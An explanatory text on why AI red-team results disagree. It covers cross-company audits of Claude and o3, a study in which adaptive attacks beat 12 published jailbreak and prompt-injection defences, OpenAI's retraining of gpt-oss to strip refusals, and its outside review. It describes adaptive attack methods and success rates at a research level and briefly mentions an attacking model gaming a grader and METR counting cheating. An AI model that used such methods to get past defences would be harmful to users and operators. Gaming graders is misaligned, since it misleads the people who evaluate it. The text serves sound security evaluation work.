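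OpenAI usually let the Claude models reason before answering, but Anthropic's main auditor tested them with extended reasoning off. This could affect the results, because the Claude models did better without reasoning in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The two reports' results for Claude Opus 4 may therefore describe two rather different systems.

Anthropic even got a different ranking when it used a second auditor of its own. This auditor, based on Sonnet 4, could look for any worrying behavior and tried many short conversations instead of a few long ones. Over 50 runs per model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. If changing the auditor inside one company can remove o3's lead, a small gap between two companies' figures is weak evidence of a real difference between models.

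In one test, OpenAI checked whether a model would keep to its standing instructions when a user tried to make it break them. Human testers had developed the conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed these conversations word for word to Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3. But OpenAI points out that the Claude models may have weaknesses that these conversations didn't expose. To find out, testers would have to develop new attacks against Claude itself.

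### Fresh attacks on 12 published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One defence, Model Armor, is a Google product, so some of the researchers were attacking their own employer's work.

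Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates of more than 90% against most of the defences. They attribute the difference mainly to the attacks used. The designers had usually tested with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general search program that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence.

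Their main attack on AI agents used one language model to write hostile text and another to rate, from 1 to 10, how close each attempt came to working. The program kept promising attempts and used them to write new ones, with a limit of 800 queries for each scenario.

The table gives results for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues measured all the figures, including those for the fixed attack, so none are the designers' own claims.

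| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Spotlighting, which marks off the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it, hardly helped. PIGuard, a filter that looks for hostile text, held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it, so some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from blocking too much.

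The fixed attack never worked on agents based on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The adaptive attack worked on the undefended version in 75% of scenarios, so a developer who had tried only the fixed attack might have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 Mini didn't need protection.

MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack from the same benchmark and got 5%, a difference that could easily be chance with only 80 scenarios. Their adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Repeating only the designers' test would have supported the 2% figure and missed this weakness.

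The paper introducing Data Sentinel, another defence, had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time. They also broke three defences that don't appear in the table: RPO (98%), Circuit Breakers (100%) and StruQ (every case they tried).

### How fair was the comparison?

The adaptive attack's success rate looks higher partly because it had up to 800 chances and needed only one success, and a defence's designers could object to that. But half of the successful searches against Gemini with Spotlighting needed no more than 14 queries. With PIGuard the median rose to 46, so the attacker did need more effort to get past that filter.

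In some experiments, the attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works, because a secret design may leak. This knowledge helped against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different instruction and checks whether it still takes the same actions. On an agent based on Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker wasn't told about MELON and in 95% when it had full knowledge of it.

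Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

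MELON looks much better if each submission is counted separately. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of contestants' submissions worked without the defence and only 0.4% with it. This might encourage a company worried about casual attackers, but it shouldn't reassure one that must prevent every attack.

Success rates per submission also depend on who is attacking, which makes them easy to misread. Contestants attacking one Gemini model succeeded 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% of the time with it. It is more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that people had learned what worked by the time they reached the second one, than that the filter made the model weaker.

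The attacks also had grading problems. Against StruQ, the attacking model got a high score by repeating the target phrase many times, which didn't show a weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to avoid counting tricks like this.

The 12 defences aren't a random sample either. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text, because their attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit fewer kinds of task, but they may be a good choice where they fit. The study therefore doesn't show that every defence fails.

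### Reviewing an experiment that is too expensive to repeat

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous someone could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

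They first trained the model to stop refusing. They then trained it to do biology with a web browser, and used 264 practice challenges to train it to hack. The retrained model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. It was slightly better than other open models on some biology tests, but it solved nothing in OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods. They also had an hour to question the study's authors.

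| Reviewers' rating | Recommendations | Adopted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 11 |

In response, OpenAI tried stronger harnesses, reported refusals and results on individual tasks more fully, and explained its assumptions about attackers with little money. It published its reasons for declining the three urgent recommendations. OpenAI later said the feedback had also changed the final training process.

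Adopting three quarters of the urgent recommendations is a good result, though the count gives a clearer sentence the same weight as a new experiment. OpenAI had also limited what the reviewers could recommend. METR (2025) reports that each of its 17 recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. A reviewer who thought the study needed another two months of work couldn't have recommended it.

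SecureBio had also worked with OpenAI on some of the study's biology tests. On average in those tests, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, with web browsing. SecureBio's involvement gave the study some outside evidence, but it also meant SecureBio was reviewing work it had contributed to.

The reviewers couldn't establish whether a better-equipped attacker would achieve more. Wallace and colleagues accept that their training data was limited and their harnesses simple, so they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. They didn't retrain the rival open models, which makes those models look weaker than they would be if an attacker retrained them, and gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

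Anyone can now download gpt-oss, so outside teams can test OpenAI's estimate of how dangerous the model can be made. If a team with a smaller budget produces a more dangerous version than OpenAI did, the estimate was too low. If the team fails, it has learned very little, because it may have lacked the money or skill.

### Settling a disagreement

Most of these disagreements have one of four causes, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

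| Cause | Example | Outcome | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different versions or safeguards | OpenAI said that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but the UK institute had broken an earlier configuration | Unsettled, because the institute never got a correctly configured copy | Both teams run the same attacks on one named version with the same settings |
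| Unequal effort or access | Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, but experts did | Settled by the experts' working attacks | The teams exchange attacks and publish their hours, budgets and access |
| Different graders | OpenAI's automated grader made Claude look easier to jailbreak than it was | Mostly settled when people read the answers | Both teams grade a shared sample without seeing each other's verdicts |
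| Different definitions of harm | The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, because weaker models could do the same things | Anthropic restored access and drafted a severity scale with other companies | The teams publish the result under both definitions |

The cheapest first step is for the teams to exchange transcripts. If their graders score the same transcripts differently, the teams can resolve that before paying for another test. Next, they should check whether they tested the same version, with the same reasoning mode and filters. Even figures from the same company may not match, because they can come from different versions. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss used a nearly finished checkpoint, while the model card gives results for the released version.

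One confirmed success shows that an attack exists, however many other attempts fail. FAR.AI's result therefore doesn't cast doubt on the UK institute's jailbreaks. FAR.AI may also have tested a better-defended system, because OpenAI had worked to block those jailbreaks before launch.

Two teams can read the same answer from a model and disagree about whether it was harmful because they define harm differently. More testing won't settle that disagreement, but the teams can at least publish results under each definition and let readers choose. METR did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing three estimates under different rules for counting cheating.

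### When the teams agree

Few public cases exist in which two teams tested the same version in comparable ways, and those cases probably aren't typical. Companies usually decide which models outsiders can test and on what terms. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each chose which of its own tests to run, and they shared the results with each other before publishing. The models had been available for some time, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out. A company expecting a bad result on a new model would have had less reason to take part.

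Anthropic expects such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and each company has to learn to use the other's models. It suggests that publishing the tests may work better on a large scale, which would let far more teams repeat a result. However, teams that use the same tests will miss the same flaws, so their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

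A method that biologists use to estimate animal populations shows how much this can matter. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch are marked. For red teams, if the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with four in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 are still undiscovered.

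Now suppose that both teams work from the same list of public jailbreaks, and eight of the flaws they find are the same. The estimate falls to 15, which would leave only one undiscovered, since the teams have found 14 between them. But the formula is only reliable if the teams search independently, and these two didn't. The system may have just as many undiscovered flaws as before, in places where neither team thought to look.
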